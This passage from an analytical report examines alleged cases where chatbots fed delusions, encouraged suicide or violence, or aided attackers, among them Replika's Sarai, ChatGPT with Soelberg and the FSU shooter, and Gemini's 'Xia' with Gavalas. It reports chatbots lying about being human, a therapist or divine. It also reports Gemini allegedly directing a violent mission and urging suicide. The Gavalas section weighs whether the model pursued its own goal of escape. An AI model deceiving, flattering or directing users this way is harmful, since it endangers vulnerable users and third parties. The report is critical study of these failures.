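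The school's monitoring software flagged a document that Emma had titled "Funeral", but not the chats. The alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. According to *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student’s Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026), the counsellor told Emma's parents, who intervened. They learned of her plans partly by luck. The lawyers also cite a test by KORA, a research group, in which the model handled teenagers' mental health crises appropriately only 7% of the time. Such a test can reveal a general weakness, but only Emma's logs can show what Gemini told her.

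### Characters that insult the user

Kentucky's case against Character.AI involves dangers other than sycophancy. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed a complaint in January 2026 with many details blacked out, then filed the full text on 7 October. It describes chats from 2025 in which one chatbot called a user who disliked their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. Another encouraged self-harm in a user who was considering it. In March 2025 a user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had called them "just a kid" with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves.

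In some of these replies, the chatbot tells the user what to do, and it is cruel rather than flattering. A model playing a bully or an abusive partner will produce the cruelty the role calls for, and training it to agree less with users would not solve this. The company would have to stop certain characters from talking about certain things, or stop children from talking to those characters.

It is unclear how these chats came about, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, so some may have come from people testing the app. Coleman alleges that at least some of the users were children. Character.AI did not immediately respond in October. In January it told a reporter that it had stopped users under 18 in the United States from having open-ended chats, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October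 and couldn't (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). That is mildly reassuring about the current service, but one reporter can try only a few of its many characters.

### Deception about being real

In early 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, began having episodes of confusion. He was exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to visit in New York. His family tried to persuade him to stay at home. On his way to catch the train he accidentally fell, injuring his head and neck, and he died on 28 March after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death.

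This is a clear case of direction, since the chatbot proposed the trip and supplied an address. It was also plainly deceptive. But the address, "123 Main Street", looks like a placeholder, and a system trying to get Wongbandue to a particular place would have needed a real one. More probably, the model was continuing a flirtation in which an invitation with an address was the natural next step. This was just as dangerous for him as a deliberate trick would have been.

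Clear, repeated statements that Billie was software might have prevented the trip, although a confused person could forget or disbelieve them. They would do less in most of the other cases. Adam Raine knew that he was talking to ChatGPT. Michael Lines, who survived and is suing OpenAI, also knew which product he was using, but alleges that GPT-4o spoke to him as God. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes him writing "I need you to help me" and the chatbot answering "I'm not going anywhere," when referring him to a crisis line would have been more useful.

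A chatbot's claims to be human, a therapist or divine have different effects. Billie's claim to be human gave Wongbandue someone to go and meet. Kentucky and Garcia both allege that characters claimed to be licensed therapists, which can make a troubled teenager feel that they have already sought help. A chatbot's claim to be God gives its replies more authority than a friend's or doctor's advice, if the user believes it.

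### What these cases share with harm to others

In several of these accounts the chatbot drew the user away from other people, and families have alleged the same in cases of violence. Alice Carrier's mother says that ChatGPT criticised Alice's partner. Jacob Irwin, who survived what he describes as delusions that ChatGPT encouraged, told Good Morning America that it became "me and the AI versus the world". Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT taught him to trust no one else, according to Fortune.

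But the isolation takes a different form in the two groups. ChatGPT told Adam Raine that his brother loved him but didn't fully know him, which made the brother a less useful confidant but not a threat. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that Gemini allegedly told Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died in October 2025, that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". Someone who believes their family are enemies may attack them, rather than just withdraw as someone who feels misunderstood might.

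Secrecy also has different effects before a suicide and before an attack. A chatbot that helps a suicidal person hide their distress keeps away the people most likely to save them. Secrecy before an attack also hides the plan from the victims and the police. In both cases, a relative who reads the messages in time may be able to prevent the act. Emma's parents were able to do so because an alert eventually reached them.

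The Belgian man and Madison both allegedly came to see death as a mission with another life after it, and Sewell's last messages can be read as describing a reunion. Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini gave his son a violent mission to free it, then urged him to kill himself after the mission failed. The same story, in which a beloved AI needs its user to do something final, could therefore lead to violence or suicide.

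But a suicide doesn't require a story of this kind. According to their families, Raine and Shamblin were in despair and ChatGPT agreed with them, without giving them any false belief about the world. Suicidal thoughts also come up constantly in conversations with chatbots. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or some 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal thinking or planning in a given week. A wish to kill someone else is much rarer, and in the cases of Soelberg and Gavalas it allegedly depended on a delusion about who the enemy was.

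## Cases in which a chatbot endorsed or directed violence

Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he was going to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot encouraged the plan, which he already had. A British judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence about him. In the later Soelberg and Gavalas cases, ChatGPT allegedly helped convince Soelberg that his mother was an enemy, and Gemini allegedly sent Gavalas out with knives. Most public information about these two cases comes from lawsuits and from chats that somebody chose to publish.

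### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

Police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on the morning of 25 December 2021. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

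*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the dates of Chail's preparations and his conversations on Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Krook quotes some replies from Sarai, the companion Chail created there.

| Date in 2021 | Chail's preparations | Conversations with Sarai |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Decides to kill the Queen | |
| February to April | Applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family | |
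| September | Searches for "Sandringham Christmas" | |
| 9 November | Buys the crossbow | |
| 2 December | | Joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | | Says he is an assassin; Sarai replies, "I'm impressed" |
| 11 December | | Says he will probably die; Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | | Says his purpose is to kill the Queen; Sarai replies, "That's very wise" |
| 21 December | Records a video announcing the attack | |
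| 22 December | Books a train to Windsor | Asks whether he could act earlier than planned; Sarai reassures him |
| 24 December | Is in Windsor | Says he will die tomorrow; Sarai objects, but agrees that they will be united in death |

Chail had been planning the attack for most of a year and had owned the crossbow for three weeks before he opened the app. He said he mainly wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians. Hilliard concluded that Chail had formed the idea before he became psychotic.

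Sarai encouraged Chail by approving of his plan and, according to Krook, telling him that he would be able to carry it out. It may also have given him a little information. Chail wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle, and he went to Windsor although he had earlier looked up Sandringham, the country house where the Queen usually spent Christmas. But the press was reporting that week that she would stay at Windsor, and Chail may have rewritten parts of the journal later.

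In the exchanges that Hilliard describes, Sarai objected to Chail's death but never to the Queen's. Chail told police that he gave himself up because, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. The persona that had called the killing wise may therefore have helped to prevent it. It is hard to find a consistent aim behind both replies, but a chatbot playing a devoted girlfriend could easily produce them, since the character would support her partner's plans and fear losing him.

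These replies are also a tiny sample, since Chail exchanged thousands of sexually charged messages with Sarai (Durbin, Mackintosh and White, 2023). His later statements are an uncertain guide to the rest, because he had seen or heard imaginary figures since childhood and came to believe that one of them, a woman, was Sarai. He continued to experience "Sarai" in hospital until he received antipsychotic medication. When he told a psychiatrist that his "angels" had encouraged him but never told him to kill the Queen, he was describing these figures as well as the software.

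The three psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail had been. Two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had become psychotic. The third, instructed by the prosecution, saw a lonely and naive young man who knew Sarai was an AI. They disagreed less about the chatbot's effect on him. One of the Broadmoor psychiatrists thought his loneliness and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and the prosecution's psychiatrist thought its support might have reinforced his intentions.

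Hilliard recorded both opinions but did not find that the chatbot had caused the crime. Krook wrongly says that Hilliard found its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, and that the arrest took place at Buckingham Palace. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the arrest but still bore significant responsibility. He imposed nine years in custody and five more on licence, and ordered that Chail remain at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison. He reduced the sentence for mental disorder, youth, remorse, a clean record and the guilty pleas, but not for anything Sarai had written.

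### Stein-Erik Soelberg, and a killing in Readfield

Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police say he killed her and then himself in early August 2025. He had been posting his conversations with ChatGPT online. Two reporters found dozens of hours of this material, featuring a persona he called "Bobby", according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*.

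The public chats show the chatbot supporting his delusions. CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* describes videos in which ChatGPT tells Soelberg that he isn't mentally ill, supports his fear of a conspiracy and claims that he has a divine mission. Some of the chats he posted also included suggestions that his mother might be part of the conspiracy, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over Role In Murder–Suicide*, which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

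Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that his mother was spying on him and that delivery drivers, police officers and friends were working against him. It also alleges that ChatGPT agreed when he said his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents.

In at least one exchange, it is unclear whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first raised the suspicion. ABP Live reports the allegation that ChatGPT said a blinking light on Adams's printer was a surveillance device. CBS News says the chatbot affirmed a belief Soelberg already had about the printer. ChatGPT encouraged a delusion if Soelberg raised the suspicion, but it gave him a new reason to fear his mother if it raised the suspicion itself.

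The public chats do not show Soelberg discussing a plan to kill his mother or himself. But he chose what to post, so they may over-represent replies that impressed him, and they leave out whatever he kept private in his last days. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI has declined to give the estate the full history. The missing chats also weaken some of the estate's own claims, such as its allegation that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg speak to a mental health professional, which only the complete logs could establish.

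OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the allegations. Soelberg was using GPT-4o, and the company told the news agency AFP that newer safeguards, including those in GPT-5, had cut substandard responses by 65% to 80%, according to The Brussels Times' *ChatGPT allegedly spurred man to kill his mother*. Soelberg's son Erik said his father's alcoholism might have contributed to his decline, but he considered ChatGPT the main influence. Kang (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In Murder-Suicide*, reported a second lawsuit in January.

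On the public evidence, this was encouragement, because ChatGPT endorsed the belief behind the killing. Nothing published shows it proposing violence, and a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him could move out or call the police instead. ChatGPT may still have contributed more to this killing than Sarai did to Chail's plan. Chail had chosen his target long before he used Replika, whereas Soelberg, if the estate is right, came to see his mother as an enemy partly through his conversations with ChatGPT.

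A killing in Readfield, Maine, six months earlier looks similar, but much less is known about the chatbot's part in it. Samuel Whittemore killed his wife, Margaux, in February 2025 and also attacked his mother. A state psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and had come to believe that his wife was part machine. This is good evidence of heavy use and of a delusion, but without the chats, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT encouraged the belief or challenged it, or whether Whittemore ever mentioned it to the chatbot. The case therefore cannot yet be placed under any of the four contributions.

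### Jonathan Gavalas and "Xia"

Gavalas, 36, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business in Florida. In August 2025 he began talking to Gemini about video games, travel and the breakdown of his marriage. His family says he had no history of mental illness, though he was under considerable strain. Public records described in Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* show that he was facing a domestic violence charge and that the couple had stopped paying their mortgage.

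Gavalas soon switched to a voice mode that responds to the emotion in a user's voice, and then paid for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time. He called the chatbot Xia, and it called him its husband. According to his father's lawsuit, filed in March 2026, the chatbot claimed to be a conscious superintelligence in "digital captivity" and told Gavalas that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. It also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and offered to find him an arms dealer.

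The lawsuit says that in late September, Gemini sent Gavalas to a storage centre near Miami International Airport. It told him a truck would arrive carrying a humanoid robot, which would become Gemini's body. It told him to intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. Gavalas drove for about 90 minutes and waited there with knives and tactical gear.

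No truck came. Gemini allegedly called off the mission, telling him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him. On 1 October it sent him back for a medical mannequin, which it said was in a storage room, and gave him a door code that didn't work. It then told him that they could be together only if he left his body. He wrote that he was terrified of dying, and Gemini reassured him. He killed himself on 2 October.

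If the complaint quotes the chats fairly, the chatbot directed Gavalas to commit violence. It named the place, the target and the act, whereas Sarai approved a plan that Chail had brought to it. Nobody else was hurt, but apparently only because the truck did not exist. Beck writes in *The Rabbit Hole* that Gavalas planned to kill the driver and any witnesses, and the driver of an ordinary truck that arrived at the wrong moment could have been in danger.

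### Whether Gavalas knew it was role-play

Google says the conversations were a long fantasy role-play, according to TIME. The strongest counterargument in the lawsuit is that Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were having a "role playing experience" and Gemini said no. If a user asks that question sincerely, a false answer is especially dangerous because it removes his reason for treating the rest of the conversation as fiction.

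But Gemini also reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, according to To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, a *Wall Street Journal* report that draws on the transcripts. Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026) says the *Journal* later counted at least 12 attempts to break the fantasy and seven referrals to a crisis line, one of them apparently sent after his death.

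Gavalas repeatedly brought the persona back. When Gemini wrote that it could not feel love as a human does, he protested that he had taught it to, and it immediately agreed that they were husband and wife. In the four hours before his death, he prompted it to return to character at least four times. NDTV (2026), summarising the same analysis, reports that he had also asked for the real companies and locations used in the missions.

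Gemini did break character, but not for long. This weakens the lawsuit's claim, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, that Google designed it to "never break character". Gavalas and Gemini exchanged more than 4,700 messages. If about half were Gemini's, it tried to interrupt the fantasy roughly once in every 200 replies. A warning gives little protection to someone who badly wants the story to be true if they can cancel it with one message.

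The complaint also says that Google's systems attached 38 "sensitive query" flags to Gavalas's account in about five weeks, and that the company never restricted it. IBTimes UK dates the flags from August to early October. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether Google's human reviewers ever saw the most alarming conversations (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). The flags had little value as a safeguard if no reviewer saw those conversations, and Google would have to explain why reviewers left the account open if they did.

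Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and pointed him to a crisis line "many times". It also says that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that its models "are not perfect". In its motion to dismiss the case, Google says that Gemini once tried to end a conversation out of concern for Gavalas's safety, and that he replied that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck described it.

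Both sides could be quoting the logs accurately, as in Adam Raine's case. Gavalas's father found about 2,000 printed pages of chats, but the complaint does not include full transcripts, so readers cannot see what Gavalas wrote just before the messages it quotes.

### Was "free me" a goal or a story?

On the surface, the missions look like recruitment. Xia stated a goal, told Gavalas that he was the person to achieve it, and changed the plan when the first attempt failed. Edelson stresses that Gemini sent Gavalas to real places. He could drive to the storage centre and see that it existed, which made the rest of the story more believable. The address that "Big sis Billie" gave Thongbue Wongbandue, by contrast, looked like a placeholder.

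However, a real address is weak evidence of a real goal, especially if Gavalas had asked for an address, because a model can easily put an actual building in a spy story. Everything that was supposed to free Xia was missing, including the robot, the truck and the mannequin. This alone isn't decisive, because a system could pursue a real goal based on false information. But such a system would have reason to check its information after the first failure. Gemini instead explained the failure by adding to the story and sent Gavalas to look for another imaginary body.

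Gavalas's death fits a goal of escape even less well, because it gave the model no body and removed the only person trying to free it. It would make sense as the end of a tragic romance in which the lovers meet in another world. The crisis-line referrals also count against a consistent plan, since a system using Gavalas to escape would probably not suggest that he talk to someone who might stop him.

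If Google designed Gemini to maximise engagement, as the lawsuit alleges, the model might have been pursuing Gavalas's attention rather than freedom, and using the missions to keep it. But a system planning ahead to keep him talking would have avoided his death, which ended the conversation. Training could instead have taught the model to favour whatever reply would please him most at that moment, regardless of where the conversation was going. That would explain why it returned to character so readily, even if it had no plan to keep him talking or to escape.

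Gemini was most likely continuing a story that Gavalas had come to believe. In the Miami Herald's report, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says more broadly that such a system is "not an entity with a self purpose or agenda". That may be right about Gemini in these chats, but it is a general view about AI, not a finding from the logs. The agents in AISI's tests did pursue a goal through other people, so whether Gemini had a goal of its own has to be judged from evidence about this model and these conversations.

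The complete logs would show who introduced the captivity, the robot body, the weapons and the instruction to leave no witnesses. If Gavalas suggested most of these, Gemini was mainly encouraging him. If Gemini introduced them and kept pressing when he hesitated, the case that it directed him would be much stronger. The logs alone could not establish recruitment, though, because a chatbot that was only telling a story might also introduce new dangers and urge the hero on.

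Google could learn more about whether the model was seeking a body or continuing an adventure story by rerunning the conversation many times from just before the first mission, with the same model and settings. In one version, the text would say that Xia already had a body and was free. If the model had been seeking a body, it should then stop sending Gavalas to find one, but if it was continuing a story, it would probably invent another mission. In a second version, Gavalas would say that he wanted to stay at home and write the mission as fiction. The model could still continue the story, but if it was trying to get the robot, it should try to change his mind.

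A third version would give the model a browser, email and money. If it tried to obtain a body itself, or contacted other people about its freedom without being prompted, that would be considerable evidence of a goal beyond the conversation. Gemini's written reasoning from the original chats might also help, if Google kept it. Notes on how to get Gavalas to comply would suggest that Gemini had such a goal, whereas it may have been telling a story if the notes were about building suspense, though neither would be conclusive. Without such evidence, the case supports an allegation that Gemini directed Gavalas, but not a conclusion that it recruited him.

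### Texas and North Carolina

In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI and Google. One family's 17-year-old son, who is autistic, had complained to a chatbot that his parents limited his screen time. In a screenshot in the complaint, the chatbot replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents.

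The boy did not kill his parents, and the chatbot did not tell him to. But its reply encouraged him by treating an ordinary household rule as comparable to abuse and expressing sympathy for people who had killed over abuse. It came close to direction because, in the published exchange, it was the chatbot that raised the subject of killing. Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit at the time, but said it was developing a separate model for teenagers that would be less likely to produce sensitive content. The companies agreed to settle this case and Megan Garcia's in January 2026, so there will be no trial to establish what effect the reply had.

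In the North Carolina case, James Gates sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. He says that he was violently ill for about three days in July 2025, and that in September he found a note in her handwriting listing substances and doses, with reminders to delete her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026). No court has found that she poisoned him or tried to.

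The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her by strengthening her fears that her husband was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing, and that it supplied operational details. *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (CBS News, 2026) also quotes the claim that ChatGPT "invented new reasons for her to fear her husband". ChatGPT would have directed violence if it also proposed steps in a plan to kill him, but the published excerpts mostly show it answering questions. Any answers she received after July could not have contributed to that illness.

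OpenAI said that it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement, but did not comment on what ChatGPT had written. According to the lawsuit, the wife told ChatGPT that she was asking to protect herself because her husband might try to poison her. When she asked whether a poison would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". On this account, ChatGPT helped with a murder without endorsing it, because it treated her as the intended victim.

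## Attackers who asked a chatbot for information

In the North Carolina case, the wife allegedly gave ChatGPT an innocent reason for her questions about poison. People who later committed attacks have sometimes given a chatbot no reason, and it has still answered. In these cases the attackers had their own intent and plan, and the chatbot mainly supplied information. The dispute is over whether it should have detected the purpose of the questions, and whether the company should have warned somebody.

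On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings against harmful acts.

Tristan Roberts, 18, murdered his mother in Prestatyn, Wales, in October 2025 and received a life sentence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* (2026). A court report carried by updategamers says he asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for advice. The OECD's *Teenager Uses AI Chatbot to Plan and Execute Mother's Murder in Wales* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says a chatbot first refused and then advised him.

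### The Florida State University shooting

Prosecutors say that Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, killed two people and wounded several others near the student union of Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* describes more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, dating back to March 2024, that the local state attorney's office released. They are a much fuller record than the excerpts in a typical complaint.

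Ikner used ChatGPT for much of his daily life, asking about homework, haircuts and his weight, and having it write messages to women he liked. He also told it repeatedly that he was suicidal, said he identified with fascists, and brought up the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh, at least three times. The night before the shooting, he wrote that God had given up on him.

On the morning of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and how many victims it usually took to get media attention. ChatGPT answered, and said a shooting there with several victims would almost certainly make national news. Over about two hours, it also told him when the student union was busiest and how to operate his guns. It asked what he planned to use a weapon for and offered to recommend a suitable one. He sent his last question, about one of the guns, three minutes before the shooting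 began.

A helpful shop assistant might make the same offer, but one who had heard the man's other questions that morning would probably have stopped serving him.

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men who died, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions (quoted in Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). Her lawyer goes further, claiming that Ikner and ChatGPT planned the shooting together and that nobody ever flagged their conversations as concerning (CBS News, 2026, *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*). OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

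The messages Florida Phoenix quotes don't support the claim of joint planning, because ChatGPT doesn't propose or approve an attack in any of them. State authorities have said that ChatGPT told Ikner what time and place would maximise the number of victims, but in Florida Phoenix's account he asked only when the building was busiest. The answers about publicity are more troubling, because if Ikner wanted attention, confirming that a shooting would get it gave him some encouragement as well as information, whether or not ChatGPT expressed approval.

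OpenAI's defence is accurate about most of the individual answers. A student could have learned when his own student union was busy by going there. But the defence doesn't account for the order of the questions. A public web page gives every reader the same facts. If Ikner asked about a shooting at FSU and about his guns in the same conversation, ChatGPT's later answers also depended on his earlier questions. The facts may have made little difference to him, but ChatGPT missed a strong warning sign.

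OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting and gave it to the police. The company did not answer Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system worked.

No jury has yet considered any of this. The criminal trial was due to start in October 2026, but WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that it has been moved to 8 June 2027. The defence is still working on issues that include Ikner's mental state. He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In May his lawyer argued that the chats and Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI had complicated the case, but the judge disagreed, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026). Both sides may want to use the chats, since the questions about timing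 suggest planning and the messages about God and suicide bear on his state of mind. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the civil suits, most recently in November (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

### Tests with users who signal violent plans

None of the messages that Florida Phoenix quotes announces a plan, so Ikner's intent was arguably hard to see. Many chatbots have done badly even when the intent was much clearer. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Replika. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.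 In each, the supposed teenager first appeared to be planning an attack and then asked about places to target and weapons, according to CCDH's *Killer Apps*.

The testers collected more than 700 responses, or about four per chatbot in each scenario. The chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and actively discouraged violence in only 12% of responses, according to AI Productivity's *8 of 10 AI Chatbots Willingly Help Plan Violent Attacks*. Many of the responses that withheld help apparently didn't try to change the user's mind.

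IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Only Claude reliably discouraged the user. DeepSeek ended one reply with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", and Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

Gizmodo noted that the study seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. The 75% figure depends on what counts as help, since the address of a public building is very different from advice on weapons. Because every scenario involved an attacker, the test couldn't show whether chatbots that scored well would also refuse harmless questions from hunters or novelists. The study is still good evidence that refusal was possible, because some chatbots refused requests that others answered. CCDH's claim that most companies are choosing not to use the available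 safeguards is harder to establish, since a company may have tried to make its model refuse and failed.

These results are a year old, and some newer models do better. In the *DelusionEval* test, for example, GPT-5.4 helped with self-harm or violence much less often than GPT-4o. But an attacker who never states a plan and spreads the relevant questions over months, among requests for help with outfits and essays, is harder to recognise than CCDH's teenagers were. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks show only as a pattern across conversations, and says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to notice them.

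OpenAI has also restricted some answers regardless of the user's apparent intent. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, and would be able to end chats in which a user seemed fixated on violence. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests violent intent. The limits on past attacks will frustrate some historians and journalists, but ChatGPT has no reliable way to check the reason a user gives for asking.

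### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed Ikner's messages before the FSU shooting. Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, however, staff had read some of the attacker's messages and argued about them.

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. OpenAI's rule was to notify the police of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned the account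 but told nobody, because it found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026).

After OpenAI banned her account, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second one. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had published her name, and then passed it to them, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

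Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of the second set of chats. It reports that ChatGPT repeatedly answered the shooter's questions about building and using guns, sometimes after first refusing, and called a photograph of a homemade gun part "super cute". ChatGPT also reportedly agreed that she was immoral and sadistic, and wrote violent scenes featuring her when she asked. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT encouraged her as well as giving her information, although the idea of an attack was hers in the exchanges described.

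This evidence is weaker than the FSU logs. The reporter reviewed material from the chat history and spoke to unnamed sources, but the public can't check the chats. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that an earlier article in the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Van Rootselaar may also have had a human accomplice. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, who allegedly gave her advice and money during the last six months and talked to her daily on Discord, a messaging platform. Bryant has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy to commit murder. According to Mother Jones, the court documents don't mention ChatGPT, but they describe conversations about some of the same weapons and possible targets. If the allegations are true, she was working out the attack in conversations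 with both ChatGPT and Bryant, and Bryant, unlike ChatGPT, could knowingly approve of it.

In a letter dated 23 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Narcity's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman 'deeply sorry' over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

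OpenAI had by then promised Canada's government stronger protocols and a direct contact for the police. The threshold it published on 28 April still refers to an "imminent and credible risk", but the company now applies it more flexibly. A case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. Trained staff review what the software flags and pass the most serious cases on for a fuller investigation, with advice from mental health experts on difficult ones. OpenAI says that under the revised rules it would report the account it banned in June 2025, according to Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*

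### Should companies have to tell the police?

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The case for a duty to report is that a company may be the only one to see a threat, and that banning a user protects its service but not the people under threat.

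It is unclear whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. They had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and in June 2025 the attack was still eight months away. A report of violent scenarios might have changed how they saw those visits, or it might only have led to another similar visit.

The main practical objection is that attacks are extremely rare, so even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and ten of them will discuss and then carry out an attack this year. Its software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the wrongly flagged users, but also one of the real attackers.

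| Stage | Future attackers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | about 100 million |
| Flagged by the software | 9 | about 100,000 |
| Reported to the police | 8 | about 1,000 |

If the company had to report everything its software flagged, only about one report in 11,000 would concern a future attacker. After human review, about one in 126 would. If catching the ninth attacker required reviewers to report 10,000 harmless users instead of 1,000, another 9,000 people would have their private messages exposed and might get a visit from the police.

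Some of these "false alarms" would still be useful. A person who was never going to attack anyone may urgently need help, and a visit may stop someone who would otherwise have carried out an attack. But the police have to follow up every report before they know which ones matter, and a busy force may start treating them as routine.

Privacy matters for safety too. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect the police to read those messages, some will stop writing them, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. Determined attackers could move to a less monitored service or run a model on their own computer. In CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*, the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau raises a similar objection to Canada's proposed online safety law, which he expects to push children towards smaller,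 riskier platforms.

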